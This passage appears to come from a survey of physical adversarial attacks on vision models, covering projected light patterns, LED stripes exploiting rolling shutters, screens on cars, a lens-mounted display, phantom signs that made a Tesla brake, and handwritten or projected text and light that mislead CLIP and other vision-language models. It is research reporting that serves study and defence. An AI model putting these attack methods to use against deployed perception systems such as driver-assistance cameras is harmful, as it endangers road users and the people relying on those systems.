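Huang and Ling made each pattern for one classifier and left the camera where it had been during training. In *CAPAA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added up the gradients from ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception v3 to design one projection to fool all three. To handle camera movement, they used an attention map like the Grad-CAM heatmaps described earlier to concentrate the pattern on the object, because a pattern on the background can disappear behind the object or leave the frame when the camera moves.

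They tested ten scenes at seven camera settings: the original, four changes of angle of up to 30 degrees, and two changes of focal length. Their untargeted attack succeeded 82.0% of the time on average across four perturbation sizes, compared with 64.7% for Huang and Ling's method, which could use a separate pattern for each classifier.

In their ablations, removing the attention map left the success rate at 82.0%. Concentrating the light on the object made the pattern fainter but no more successful, which doesn't support the claim that attention makes the attack more robust to camera movement. Keeping the map but making a separate pattern for each classifier lowered the rate to 61.8%, so the gain came from attacking several classifiers at once. This is surprising, since a pattern made for one classifier has an easier task. A likely explanation is that a pattern that has to fool three models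 can't depend on the exact pixel values that matter to only one of them, so it survives small errors in the simulation.

The paper calls the method "classifier-agnostic", but this holds mainly for classifiers included in the optimisation. On four others, success ranged from 29.3% for a Swin transformer to 58.2% for MobileNetV3, only about two to four percentage points above the older method. When the researchers included a vision transformer, ViT-Base-16, and attacked a teddy bear, the attack fooled it 75% of the time from the original camera position but no more than 20% of the time across all positions. (*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) takes light attacks beyond classifiers to vision-language models.)

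Han, Deng and Huang optimise over 18 viewpoints, whereas Li, Zhao and colleagues still used only one. They photograph the scene from each viewpoint under several projected patterns and reconstruct it by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged discs, each with a position, orientation, size, opacity, colour and roughness. The program can then render what a camera would record from a given viewpoint under any projected pattern, and can compute gradients through the rendering.

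For a targeted attack, their method, VIPA, looks for the projector pattern x′ that achieves roughly this:

maximise the average over viewpoints v of Σₖ wₖ log Pₖ(y | R(x′, v))

R(x′, v) is the rendered photograph, Pₖ(y) is classifier k's confidence in the target label y, and wₖ is the weight given to that classifier. This is close to EOT, but uses a reconstruction of the real scene instead of generic rotations and changes of size. The viewpoints are fixed, so a pattern might fail from others, just as Athalye and Sutskever's cat image failed at zoom levels between the five they had optimised for. Han, Deng and Huang therefore tested each pattern from 20 new viewpoints.

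The experiments used five scenes and three classifiers: Inception v3, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt v2. The table averages the results over three limits on the size of the perturbation.

| Method | One pattern for all three classifiers | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Ling (SPAA) | No | 58.3% | 7.2% |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues (CAPAA) | Yes | 56.9% | 18.8% |
| Han, Deng and Huang (VIPA), separate patterns | No | 67.1% | 21.8% |
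| Han, Deng and Huang (VIPA) | Yes | 74.9% | 32.0% |

The 7.2% for Huang and Ling's method is far below the 42% to 98% they reported with a fixed camera. The two tests also used different classifiers and visibility limits, so camera movement may not account for all the drop. The newer method's average colour change was no larger than that of the older methods, so a stronger pattern doesn't explain its advantage.

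The untargeted rates probably include some ordinary mistakes. Han, Deng and Huang take the label that each classifier gives most often to the unattacked scene and count any other label as a success. If a classifier alternates between "wall clock" and "analog clock" as the camera moves, some of those changes would count as successes even without an attack. The targeted rates are more reliable evidence, as they were for the lens stickers.

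In a separate test on three new scenes, they varied the number of viewpoints in the optimisation.

| Viewpoints in the optimisation | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

This is the best evidence that planning for several viewpoints makes a projection robust to camera movement, because everything else stayed the same. Targeted success was still rising between 12 and 18 viewpoints, so adding more might help, although the researchers found that too many can make the reconstruction fail. The scene also matters a great deal, since targeted success with the same 18 viewpoints was 51.5% on these three scenes and 32.0% on the original five.

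The new viewpoints varied widely in angle but little in distance. For one scene, an envelope, they ranged from 57 degrees to the left to 47 degrees to the right, but only from 63 to 75 centimetres away. The distance varied by a factor of about 1.2, the same as for Athalye's turtle, so these tests don't address Lu and colleagues' objection about a camera that approaches from far away.

The attack also takes a lot of preparation. The attacker must calibrate the projector and photograph the scene from all 18 viewpoints, and the object must stay still until the attack ends. Even a slight shift misaligns the pattern, and the attacker often has to start again. On a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4060 graphics chip, training took about 15 minutes per scene and optimisation another 30 to 45. A dark basketball was difficult because it absorbed much of the light, which weakened the pattern and spoiled the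 reconstruction. A potted plant was difficult because its leaves hid one another.

None of the methods could reliably make the classifiers label a teddy bear "sunscreen". Han, Deng and Huang attribute this to the large visual difference between the two. The difference is much smaller in one of their showcase examples, an envelope labelled "file".

### Stripes that only the camera records

Anyone who looks closely at the object can see a projected pattern, but light that flickers quickly enough can look steady to a person and still leave stripes in a camera's picture. Most phone cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the sensor one after another. If a lamp flickers while the camera takes a picture, some rows receive more light than others, which produces horizontal stripes.

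Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used this effect to choose a wrong label. They lit objects with coloured LEDs whose brightness f(t) varied too fast for people to see. The camera records

image = ambient image + LED image × g(y)

where the ambient image shows the scene without the LEDs, the LED image shows it with only the LEDs at full power, and g(y) is the average of f(t) while row y is exposed. There is one such equation for each colour. Each row has a single colour of added light across its whole width, so the attacker can design stripes but not dots or shapes.

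The attacker also can't know when somebody will press the shutter, and the timing affects how high or low the stripes appear in the image. Sayles and colleagues therefore used EOT with random time shifts, as well as changes of viewpoint and colour. Li, Song and colleagues had solved a similar problem with their looping video pattern.

Exposure time limits how fine the stripes can be. On the Samsung Galaxy S7 used in the tests, each row starts its exposure about 10 microseconds after the one above it. At an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, every row gathers light for as long as the shutter takes to advance 50 rows. Shrinking the photograph to 252 rows combines every 12 camera rows into one, so each flash of light spreads over about 4 rows of the smaller image. At 1/750 of a second it spreads over 11 rows, and at 1/250 over 33, which blurs most of the pattern away. This matches the results of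 a test of exposure settings, in which about 94% of attacks produced the target label at 1/750 or shorter, and the attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250.

When the camera position varied, ResNet-101 labelled a coffee mug "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs exposed for 1/2000 of a second and in 72% of 194 exposed for 1/750. The researchers also photographed the objects under similar conditions without the attack, and the classifier labelled every one correctly. This control, which Li, Schmidt and Kolter's test of lens stickers lacked, shows that the light caused the errors.

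The attacker's choice of label is limited, however. Because stripes can't imitate most objects, Sayles and colleagues first ran a short untargeted attack to see which labels became more likely, then chose targets from the ten most promising labels that were not close in meaning to the real object. Success rates in simulation varied widely, even among the top three targets for each object. The model classified a street sign as "monitor" in 99% of cases, but a rifle as "binoculars" in only 35%.

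The LEDs also have to be strong relative to the ambient light, which is easier in a dim room. But an automatic camera normally responds to a dim room with a longer exposure, which blurs the stripes. The researchers could not find one signal that worked across a wide range of lighting, so they prepared several and proposed switching between them.

### Keeping the stripes still in a video

Video adds the problem that the stripes move. Suppose the same phone filmed at 30 frames per second with the same row timing. Reading its 3,024 rows at the shortest exposure would take 30.7 milliseconds, while a new frame would start every 33.3 milliseconds. If the LED repeated a 30.7-millisecond signal without pause, each frame would begin 2.6 milliseconds further into the signal than the last. The stripes would move by about a twelfth of the picture's height per frame, and the label might change with them.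 (A screen's refresh cycle can interact with a camera's shutter in a similar way.)

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, added a pause to the signal so that it repeated exactly once per frame. This holds the stripes still, but at an unknown height. The model then outputs the same wrong label from frame to frame, but the attacker can't choose which one. In outdoor tests, this version produced a stable wrong label in up to 94% of frames.

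To choose the label, the attacker has to know when each frame starts. The researchers clamped a sensor around the camera's power cable, detected the start of each frame from the magnetic field and sent the timing to the LED. This made the attack considerably harder to set up, since someone must first get access to the car, but it produced the chosen label in up to 97% of frames.

Even the simpler version needs equipment near the road. A car's classifier receives only the part of the frame that contains the sign, and this part moves and grows as the car approaches, so Guo and colleagues tracked the vehicle and continually adjusted the LED. They also needed the camera's specifications and, at minimum, the ability to run the classifier. With this setup, they could handle a moving car, at least on the stretch of road they had prepared. Lu and colleagues had used the car's movement as their main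 argument against such attacks in 2017.

### Flicker between frames

A slower flicker doesn't need to control individual rows, so it doesn't depend on a rolling shutter. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) gave every pixel in a frame the same colour shift and changed the shift from one frame to the next. Their main target, I3D, recognises human actions from 90 consecutive frames, so the attack consists of 90 × 3 = 270 numbers, one for each colour channel in each frame.

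Flicker added digitally and computed separately for each video made I3D misclassify every video, with an average colour shift of 1% of the full range. A single pattern for all videos fooled it 93.0% of the time but needed an average shift of 15.5%. A version trained at random time shifts needed no synchronisation with the video and still fooled the model 83.1% of the time.

With the largest shift capped at 20% of the range, flicker that jumped at random between the extreme values of the universal pattern also fooled I3D about 48% of the time. The optimised pattern fooled it nearly twice as often, so the pattern's design clearly matters, but the result for random flicker shows that I3D is fragile even without an optimised attack.

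For the physical test, Pony and colleagues sent the pattern over Wi-Fi to an ordinary coloured smart bulb in a room filmed at 25 frames per second. They kept the bulb at about half power so that it could get brighter or darker. The projector attacks used grey light for the same reason. The bulb couldn't change colour instantly, so they also had to smooth the pattern. In one demonstration, they prepared the flicker from an earlier recording of a similar scene, and the model labelled a person who was ironing as "drawing". The new label appeared after a delay because the flicker had to fill enough of the 90 frames, or 3.6 seconds of video, that the model processes.

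They also demonstrated the universal version, which works without a recording of the scene, but people in the room can see it flicker. They gave no success rate for either physical version. These results all concern recognizing actions and may not carry over to naming objects. A classifier that processes each frame separately would receive only a uniform tint, with three adjustable numbers per frame. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a tint can be enough to cause an error, but it gives the attacker very little control over which label the model outputs.

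## Patterns shown on screens and transparent displays, from 2020

A printed patch has a single pattern, which has to work from every position the camera might take. A screen can show a different pattern for each position, change it when another object comes into view, and go blank when there is nothing to attack. A projector can do this too, but the surface it projects onto affects how the pattern looks. However, to use a screen, the attacker has to place a powered device in the scene or on the camera.

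### Switching patterns as the camera moves

Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, attached 28-inch and 32-inch flat screens to a parked car and tried to hide the car from the detector YOLOv2, whose internals they could access. Lu and colleagues had asked in 2017 whether anyone could make a single pattern that worked under most viewing conditions, but Hoory's team used several patterns.

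The researchers filmed the car with the screens attached and marked the corners of each screen by hand in 471 training frames. A program pasted trial patterns exactly onto the screens in these frames, varied their brightness and contrast, added noise, ran the detector and adjusted the patterns using the detector's gradients. The researchers divided the frames by viewing angle and trained a separate set of patterns for each group.

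The researchers tried three objectives: lowering the detector's objectness score (its confidence that a box contains any object), its score for "car", or the product of the two. For the physical tests, they filmed the car with a phone while walking around it at a distance of four metres in an underground car park. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLOv2 did not report a car.

| View | Patterns per screen | Objectness | "Car" score | Product |
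|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back | 1 | 28.45% | 62.39% | 74% |
| Back | 2 | 40% | 81% | 67.61% |
| Back | 3 | 29.40% | 35.35% | 63.74% |
| Back | 4 | 25.13% | 17.40% | 51.89% |
| Side | 1 | 0% | 9.5% | 90% |
| Side | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Switching between patterns helped only at the back of the car, where the best result rose from 74% with one pattern to 81% with two. It fell with more than two, perhaps because there were fewer frames to train each pattern on. On the side, one fixed pattern reached 90%, the highest rate in any of the physical tests, but using two patterns cut it to 12%. Adding a screen helped more than adding a pattern. With fixed patterns, a screen on the back alone hid the car in 43% of frames, and a second screen on the side raised this to 74%.

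Combining the best settings for the back and side hid the car in 80% of frames over a quarter circle. Hoory and colleagues gave no figure for one fixed pattern over the same quarter circle, where switching should help most. They changed the patterns by hand, so they did not test whether a sensor could track the camera and switch in time. They did not report a test with blank screens either, but the patterns that scored 0% never hid the car from the side, which is partial evidence that a bright screen alone doesn't hide it from there.

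The attack was untargeted, so a car labelled "bus" counted as a success. When the researchers trained patterns to suppress "car", "bus" and "truck" together, YOLOv2 reported none of the three in 72% of frames, and mostly detected a cake, a boat, a person or a traffic light instead. The original patterns had some effect on two other cars (71% and 51%) but transferred poorly to other detectors, succeeding in at most 13.8% of frames on the similar YOLOv3 and failing on Fast R-CNN and Mask R-CNN.

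A pattern on a screen can make a detector misidentify an object that the screen isn't attached to. Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, put a screen on a moving robot car and made a second robot car's detector label a pedestrian sign as a stop sign. The attack was targeted and white-box. They grouped recorded positions of the screen and the sign by distance from the camera and trained one pattern for each group. During the attack, the first car used LiDAR to choose which pattern to show.

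The second car could also use LiDAR to check for an object where its camera reported a stop sign. The training objective therefore multiplied three numbers: the confidence in "stop sign", the objectness score, and the overlap between the false box and the real sign's box. The product is near zero if any of the three is, so a stop sign detected in the wrong place scores almost nothing, even with high confidence.

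### What a camera records from a screen

A screen emits light, but its surface also scatters some of the light in the room or street. For a matte surface, the brightness of a point on the screen, in candelas per square metre (nits), is

brightness = emitted light + r × E / π

where E is the light falling on the screen, in lux, and r is the share it scatters. Suppose a screen emits 300 nits in white areas and 0.3 in black ones, and scatters 5% of the light.

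| Light on the screen | White area | Black area | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car park, 100 lux | 302 nits | 1.9 nits | 160 to 1 |
| Direct sun, 50,000 lux | 1,096 nits | 796 nits | 1.4 to 1 |

In the sun, the pattern on the screen loses nearly all its contrast. A pale car panel that reflects 60% of the light would have a brightness of about 9,500 nits, so a camera exposing for the car would also record the screen as dark. A printed pattern doesn't have this problem, because stronger light brightens its pale and dark areas in proportion.

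A glossy screen also reflects the sun or sky. This glare can cover part of the pattern, and it moves as the camera moves. Hoory and colleagues repeated their quarter-circle test outdoors at noon on a sunny day, and the best success rate fell from 80% to 23.2%. They blamed the drop on the brighter surroundings and reflections on the screens.

Many liquid-crystal screens change in colour and contrast when viewed from the side. An attacker can compensate by photographing the screen from the relevant angles and training on the colours the camera records. Chahe and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of displayed and photographed images to predict such changes, but a network trained on photographs from one angle may not be accurate at another.

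Moiré is a pattern of false stripes that appears when a camera's pixel grid samples another fine grid, such as a screen's. In the simplest case, if the screen's pixels land 1.05 camera pixels apart, the two grids drift in and out of alignment every 21 camera pixels, producing stripes of that width. If the camera moves about 5% closer, the spacing becomes 1.10 and the stripes shrink to 11 pixels. The stripes can change faster than the displayed pattern as the camera approaches. From far away, several screen pixels blur into each camera pixel and the stripes fade.

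The last difficulty is that the screen's refresh cycle can affect how brightly the camera records the pattern. A 60 Hz screen has a cycle of 16.7 milliseconds, so an exposure of 1 millisecond covers 6% of a cycle, while an exposure of 1/30 of a second covers two whole cycles. The difference matters little if the screen's light is steady, but many screens dim by switching the light on and off. If it is on for half of each cycle, the short exposure may record the pattern at full brightness or not at all, while the long exposure always records it at half brightness.

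An exposure that covers a whole number of cycles plus a fraction reduces flicker but doesn't remove it. At 1/50 of a second, the exposure covers 1.2 cycles, and in this example some frames receive up to 40% more of the screen's light than others. With a rolling shutter, the difference appears as bands within one frame. Cameras normally use short exposures in bright light, so an attacker outdoors may have to deal with both flicker and low contrast. Switching between patterns also has a limit, because an exposure that spans a switch records a mixture of the two patterns.

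### A display in front of the lens

*Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2023) avoids some of these problems by putting the display directly in front of the camera. The device, EvilEye, has a 1.3-inch screen and a beam splitter, a piece of glass that reflects half the light and lets the other half through. The camera captures the scene through the glass with the screen's pattern reflected on top. This works like the lens stickers of 2019, except that the attacker can change the pattern or switch it off.

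As with the stickers, the pattern is out of focus, so the attack uses coloured dots. The blur also hides the display's pixel grid. The screen's colours also change on the way to the image file, and the camera's exposure and contrast settings alter them further. EvilEye handles all these changes together with a learned function T:

recorded frame = x + T(d)

where x is the scene without the pattern and d is the set of dots sent to the display. To learn T, the researchers displayed 10,000 random sets of dots. For each set, they photographed an empty scene with the display on and off, and subtracted one photograph from the other. The difference is what the dots added. They then trained a neural network to predict it from d. A simpler network, of a kind used in an earlier projector attack, had a mean squared error about 45 times as large.

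With T fixed, the attacker looks for the dots that achieve this:

maximise E[error of the model on x + T(d)] for x drawn from images of one type of sign

The search works the same way as the one for the lens stickers, using images with different backgrounds, distances, angles and light levels. It produces a universal perturbation for all signs of one type, such as stop signs, and the attacker stores one for each type. During the attack, a second sensor identifies the type of sign ahead, and the display shows the matching pattern. This sensor could be another camera, or a GPS receiver with a map of signs, but the test rig had no second sensor.

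Han and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-50 classifier, using model signs about 3 centimetres wide. The classifier mislabelled 100% of frames at up to 600 lux, 92.7% at 1,500 lux and 88.7% at 3,000 lux. Outdoors, the attack made two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, miss stop signs almost every time at up to 600 lux, but less often as the light approached 3,000 lux. The researchers compare this with an earlier attack that projected light onto signs and worked only up to about 120 lux.

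The best figure they report is over 80% at 60,000 lux, in direct sunlight. They achieved this with a grey filter in front of the display that blocked about 90% of the light from the scene but none of the light from the pattern, so the camera received as much light from the scene as it would at about 6,000 lux without the filter. Being able to dim the scene is a real advantage of working at the lens, because an attacker with a projector can't reduce the sunlight, but it makes the comparison with 120 lux much less direct.

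The transfer tests suggest that the dark filter alone didn't cause the classifier's errors, because patterns made for YOLOv3 never fooled ResNet-50, with or without the filter. The researchers also report 100% success against Google's commercial image-recognition service. That result is hard to interpret because they counted any answer without "stop sign" among its top predictions as a success, and didn't say how often the service recognised the same tiny signs without a pattern.

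The researchers measured the benefit of switching on 1,000 routes sampled from a map, each with about 100 signs. Switching patterns to match each sign worked better than using one pattern trained on every type of sign. This supports switching more strongly than Hoory's results do, probably because a stop sign and a speed limit sign differ more than two views of the same car.

To use the device, an attacker needs access to the camera and has to learn T again for each different camera model. The camera's exposure and white balance were fixed in the tests, so a camera that adjusts them automatically might record different dots from the ones T predicts.

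### Pictures of real objects

All these patterns came from calculations on a model. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues instead used ordinary pictures to fool advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). They define a phantom as a "depthless visual object" that such a system treats as real, for example a picture of a pedestrian shown on a road or of a stop sign shown on a billboard. The attacker needs no access to the model and no knowledge of machine learning.

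For the billboard test described in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's advertisement. When they played it on a 42-inch television beside a Tesla Model X driving on Autopilot, the car stopped in the road. In another test, the car braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road, although a projection has no depth for the car's radar or ultrasonic sensors to detect. The researchers suggest that Tesla chose to be cautious when the camera and the other sensors gave conflicting readings.

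Accounts differ on how briefly the picture can appear. The project's web page gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* reports that it took 420 milliseconds to fool the Tesla reliably, and that 125 milliseconds was enough for a Mobileye 630, a separate driver-assistance camera. The web page's figure therefore probably belongs to the Mobileye.

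A phantom exploits a different weakness from an adversarial perturbation. The detector correctly recognises the picture on the billboard as a stop sign, as a person would, but the system wrongly treats it as a real sign at the roadside. With the toaster patch, the label was wrong, because nothing on the table looked like a toaster to a person.

This also limits which errors a picture can cause. *MobilBye* (2019) describes projecting speed-limit signs with various numbers for a Mobileye 630, which read 71 as 70 and 88 as 80 but did not respond to 27, 43 or 200. An attacker can produce labels the system already has by showing it something similar. The real object also stays in view, so a model that gives one label per image may still label the image as that object. In Brown and colleagues' tests, a photograph of a real toaster rarely produced the label "toaster".

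Nor does a phantom need a screen. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a printed advertisement with a road sign hidden in it, which a Mobileye 630 took for a real sign. A screen mainly lets the attacker show the picture for a moment and then remove it. (Written words on a screen can mislead vision-language models in another way.)

Researchers can tell the two kinds of attack apart in an experiment by showing an ordinary picture of the target object at the same size and brightness. If the picture works as well as the computed pattern, computing the pattern gave no advantage.

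### Phones and tablets in front of face recognition, 2026

Two attacks from 2026 illustrate the difference, though both target face recognition and not the naming of objects. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, used an ordinary photograph. They laid a tablet flat below a pane of glass tilted at 45 degrees, so that a phone camera saw one person's face with another's reflected over it. The optics resemble EvilEye's, but with plain glass:

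recorded light = (1 − R) × first face + R × tablet's face

R is the share of light the glass reflects, which they estimated at about 9%. Standard optics gives about 5% for one surface at this angle, and a pane has two, so the estimate is reasonable. For both faces to contribute equally, the tablet must be about ten times as bright as the first face (0.91 / 0.09). With EvilEye's beam splitter, equal brightness would be enough.

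The first face was also a picture, shown on a laptop that the researchers dimmed until the tablet was up to ten times as bright. ArcFace, the most vulnerable of five face-recognition models, matched 32.75% of frames to the wrong person. Only 6.73% of frames matched the face on the tablet, and most of the other wrong matches were to a third person who was in neither picture. Such matches are less surprising because the researchers had set the threshold so loosely that 5% of comparisons between different people would pass. At a 1% threshold, ArcFace never matched the tablet's face. The highest match rate for that face was 9.30%, which another model reached at the 5% threshold. These averages include frames that showed the tablet's face at weak settings.

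Leonenkova and Shumitskaya showed a computed pattern on a phone held near the mouth to stop a commercial camera from recognising the phone's owner. They could not inspect the camera's software, so they trained the pattern on three public face-recognition models and relied on it to work on the camera too. Five volunteers tested five patterns each, five times per pattern. The attack succeeded in 48% of trials, or 56% when training also smoothed the pattern, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier attacks displayed on the same phone. A black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, so covering part of the face with a bright object can't explain the result.

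The researchers had expected smoothing to matter less on a screen, because a phone reproduces fine detail and colour better than a printer. The smoothed pattern still did slightly better on the real camera, succeeding in 70 of 125 trials compared with 60 of 125 for the unsmoothed one, but this difference could easily be chance.

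## When a vision-language model names the object, 2021 to 2026

The classifiers that researchers attacked from 2016 on could output only the labels fixed during their training. A vision-language model relates images to text, so it can name an object in words that nobody listed beforehand. Writing in the scene can also affect its answer, so an attacker can try adding words, which is much simpler than computing a pattern.

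### Two ways to produce a name

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together. To name an object, the user supplies candidate labels, such as "a photo of a banana" and "a photo of a toaster", and the model scores each one:

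score = scale × (image embedding · text embedding) / (length of image embedding × length of text embedding)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. CLIP multiplies it by a scale of about 100, and softmax converts the resulting scores into confidences. Suppose the similarity is 0.28 for "banana" and 0.22 for "toaster". "Banana" leads by 0.06 × 100 = 6, which gives it a confidence of about 99.8%. "Toaster" needs a lead of 4.6 to reach 99%, so the attacker has to move the difference in scores by 6 + 4.6 = 10.6, or about 0.11 in cosine similarity.

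CLIP uses the same arithmetic as an ordinary classifier, but the user can change the list of labels at any time. An attacker therefore may not know which labels a pattern has to outscore, and can't make CLIP output "toaster" if it isn't on the list. But the attacker can target any word, because the text network can compute an embedding for it.

A generative model, such as the open model LLaVA, passes the image embedding to a language model, which writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of an answer is a product:

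P(answer) = P(w₁ | image, question) × P(w₂ | image, question, w₁) × …

A vision-language model may acceptably call the same object "banana", "a ripe banana" or "some fruit", so the attacker has no single "banana" score to lower. The answer also depends on the question, which the attacker usually doesn't know. Success is harder to measure too. Some researchers give the model two options, some search its answer for a particular word, and others ask a second model to judge, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

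### The apple and the iPod

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues found units inside CLIP that respond to a concept in almost any form. One responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. If a word and a picture of what it names activate the same units, adding either to a scene should have much the same effect.

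OpenAI researchers tested CLIP by putting handwritten labels on household objects. In the best-known case, they taped a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP identified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, it was more confident in that answer than it had been in the correct one before the label was added. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* calls this a typographic attack and compares it with the toaster patch, but says it needs "no more technology than pen and paper".

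Goh and colleagues measured how often such attacks work by pasting words onto 1,000 ImageNet photographs, repeating each word at eight fixed positions. The text changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels.

| Text on the photograph | Target label | Success |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

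Most words would probably do worse, because the researchers had searched for ones that worked. To get these figures, they trained a classifier with the fixed ImageNet labels on CLIP's image features and didn't use its text network. The written word had already changed those features, so going back to a fixed list of labels doesn't remove the problem.

Later work traced the effect to particular parts of the network. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, summarises evidence that a few attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image network pass information about text into the final embedding. Attention heads move information between parts of the image. A defence called Dyslexify switches off the heads that pass on information about text. In a comparison in *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026), it raised one CLIP model's accuracy on photographs with handwritten labels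 from about 70% to 89%, which is good evidence that these heads cause much of the error.

The candidate labels may also be part of the problem. Early users of CLIP found that these mistakes were much less common when the labels were better worded. A model that has to choose between "apple" and "iPod" can't give the best answer, "an apple with a note on it."

Small pixel changes computed from CLIP's gradients can also make it misclassify images. *Pixels still beat text* compares these changes with handwritten labels and reports that the pixel changes easily switched CLIP's answer from one label to another, at least on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

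### Handwritten notes and newer models

The largest test with real handwriting is *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025). Nine people photographed 1,162 scenes with their own phones. Each scene had an object and a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The researchers made a control version of every photograph by painting over the writing in the note's colour. The note still covers the same part of the scene, so any difference in how a model names the object must come from the word.

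Each model had to choose between the object and the handwritten word. The handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. The table lists some of these models and some generative ones.

| Model | Correct, writing covered | Correct, writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
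| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models process images with the CLIP network in the first row. That network alone is right about a third of the time, while the larger LLaVA is right 85% of the time, so a language model can apparently correct many of the image network's errors. When Westerhoff and colleagues gave LLaVA an image network that had resisted the notes better, they found no clear gain in robustness, and overall performance fell.

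Among the CLIP-type models, size made no noticeable difference, but the same architecture scored from 68% to 92% depending on its training data. Larger notes also worked better, as larger patches do.

The forced choice makes these figures hard to apply to a model that answers freely. If GPT-4o described "a clock with a note that says taxi", that wouldn't count as an error, but the test doesn't allow such an answer. The test could also undercount errors, because a model answering freely might call the clock something other than the two options. It measures whether the model chooses the written word over the object's name, which is a narrower question than whether the model misidentifies the object.

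A written label can keep misleading a model as long as the model can read it. Computed patterns depend more on fine detail, and blur and noise destroyed many of Kurakin's printed perturbations. Lu, Yin and Huang changed either the appearance or the meaning of misleading text in 600 images, then asked two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, the same questions about each version. With the original text, the models answered 57.1% of the questions correctly. Blurring the text, fading it, tilting it by 6 degrees, shrinking it by half or changing its font raised this to only 64.6% on average. Deleting the text or replacing it with something neutral or meaningless raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for images without any added text.

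The misleading text also has to be relevant to the question. When the researchers replaced it with words unrelated to both the question and the picture, accuracy nearly returned to normal. A note with the word "taxi" should matter much less when somebody asks what colour the object is than when they ask what it is.

*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that can produce a chosen wrong label without using the target's exact name. They use text that only resembles the name in spelling or sound, or graphical symbols with no words. The models seem to have learned these associations from captioned images on the web. A filter that looks for the names of objects would miss these attacks.

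Handwritten notes have lost most of their effect on at least one newer commercial model. GPT-4.1-mini was right on 99.1% of the photographs from *SCAM* with visible handwriting, but on only 86.8% of images in which a program had planned the text to fit the scene, and 54.8% of those in which a vision-language model had composed the misleading text. Some of those errors may be ordinary mistakes on harder questions. Even so, a single unrelated word on a sticky note appears to be a weak version of the attack, and good results against it don't show that a model ignores misleading text in general.

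### A triangle of coloured light

An attacker can also mislead these models with light instead of written words. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, published in April 2026, describes a coloured triangle of light made with a torch, a paper cut-out and a sheet of transparent film. Unlike the projector methods described earlier, this attack doesn't require calibrating every point in the scene.

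Nine numbers define the triangle: two for the centre of a circle, one for its radius, three for the colour, and three angles that place the corners on the circle:

xᵢ = x + r × sin φᵢ and yᵢ = y + r × cos φᵢ, for i = 1, 2, 3

The circle's radius can be at most a fifth of the image's shorter side. The attack is untargeted, and the search looks for the triangle that minimises

log(confidence in the correct label) − H

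H is the entropy of the confidences, −Σ p log p, which is high when the model spreads its confidence over many labels. The first term lowers confidence in the correct label, and the second favours spreading confidence over the other labels.

A genetic algorithm, similar to the search Nichols and Jasper used with their projector, finds the triangle. It starts with 50 random triangles and stops when the top label is wrong or after 200 generations, which could take about 10,000 trials for one image. The attack is black-box, but the attacker must be able to query the model for its confidences.

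The main test was a simulation. The researchers added the triangles digitally to 300 photographs, and four CLIP variants chose among 80 labels.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, simulated triangle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 11% |

The entropy term contributed little. Without it, accuracy under attack was only 2 to 5 points higher.

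These figures probably overstate what a torch can do. The simulated triangle is half opaque and can have any colour, so it can presumably darken a bright surface, which added light cannot. The search also finds a new triangle for every photograph. For the physical tests, the researchers used only colours that their film produced in front of the camera.

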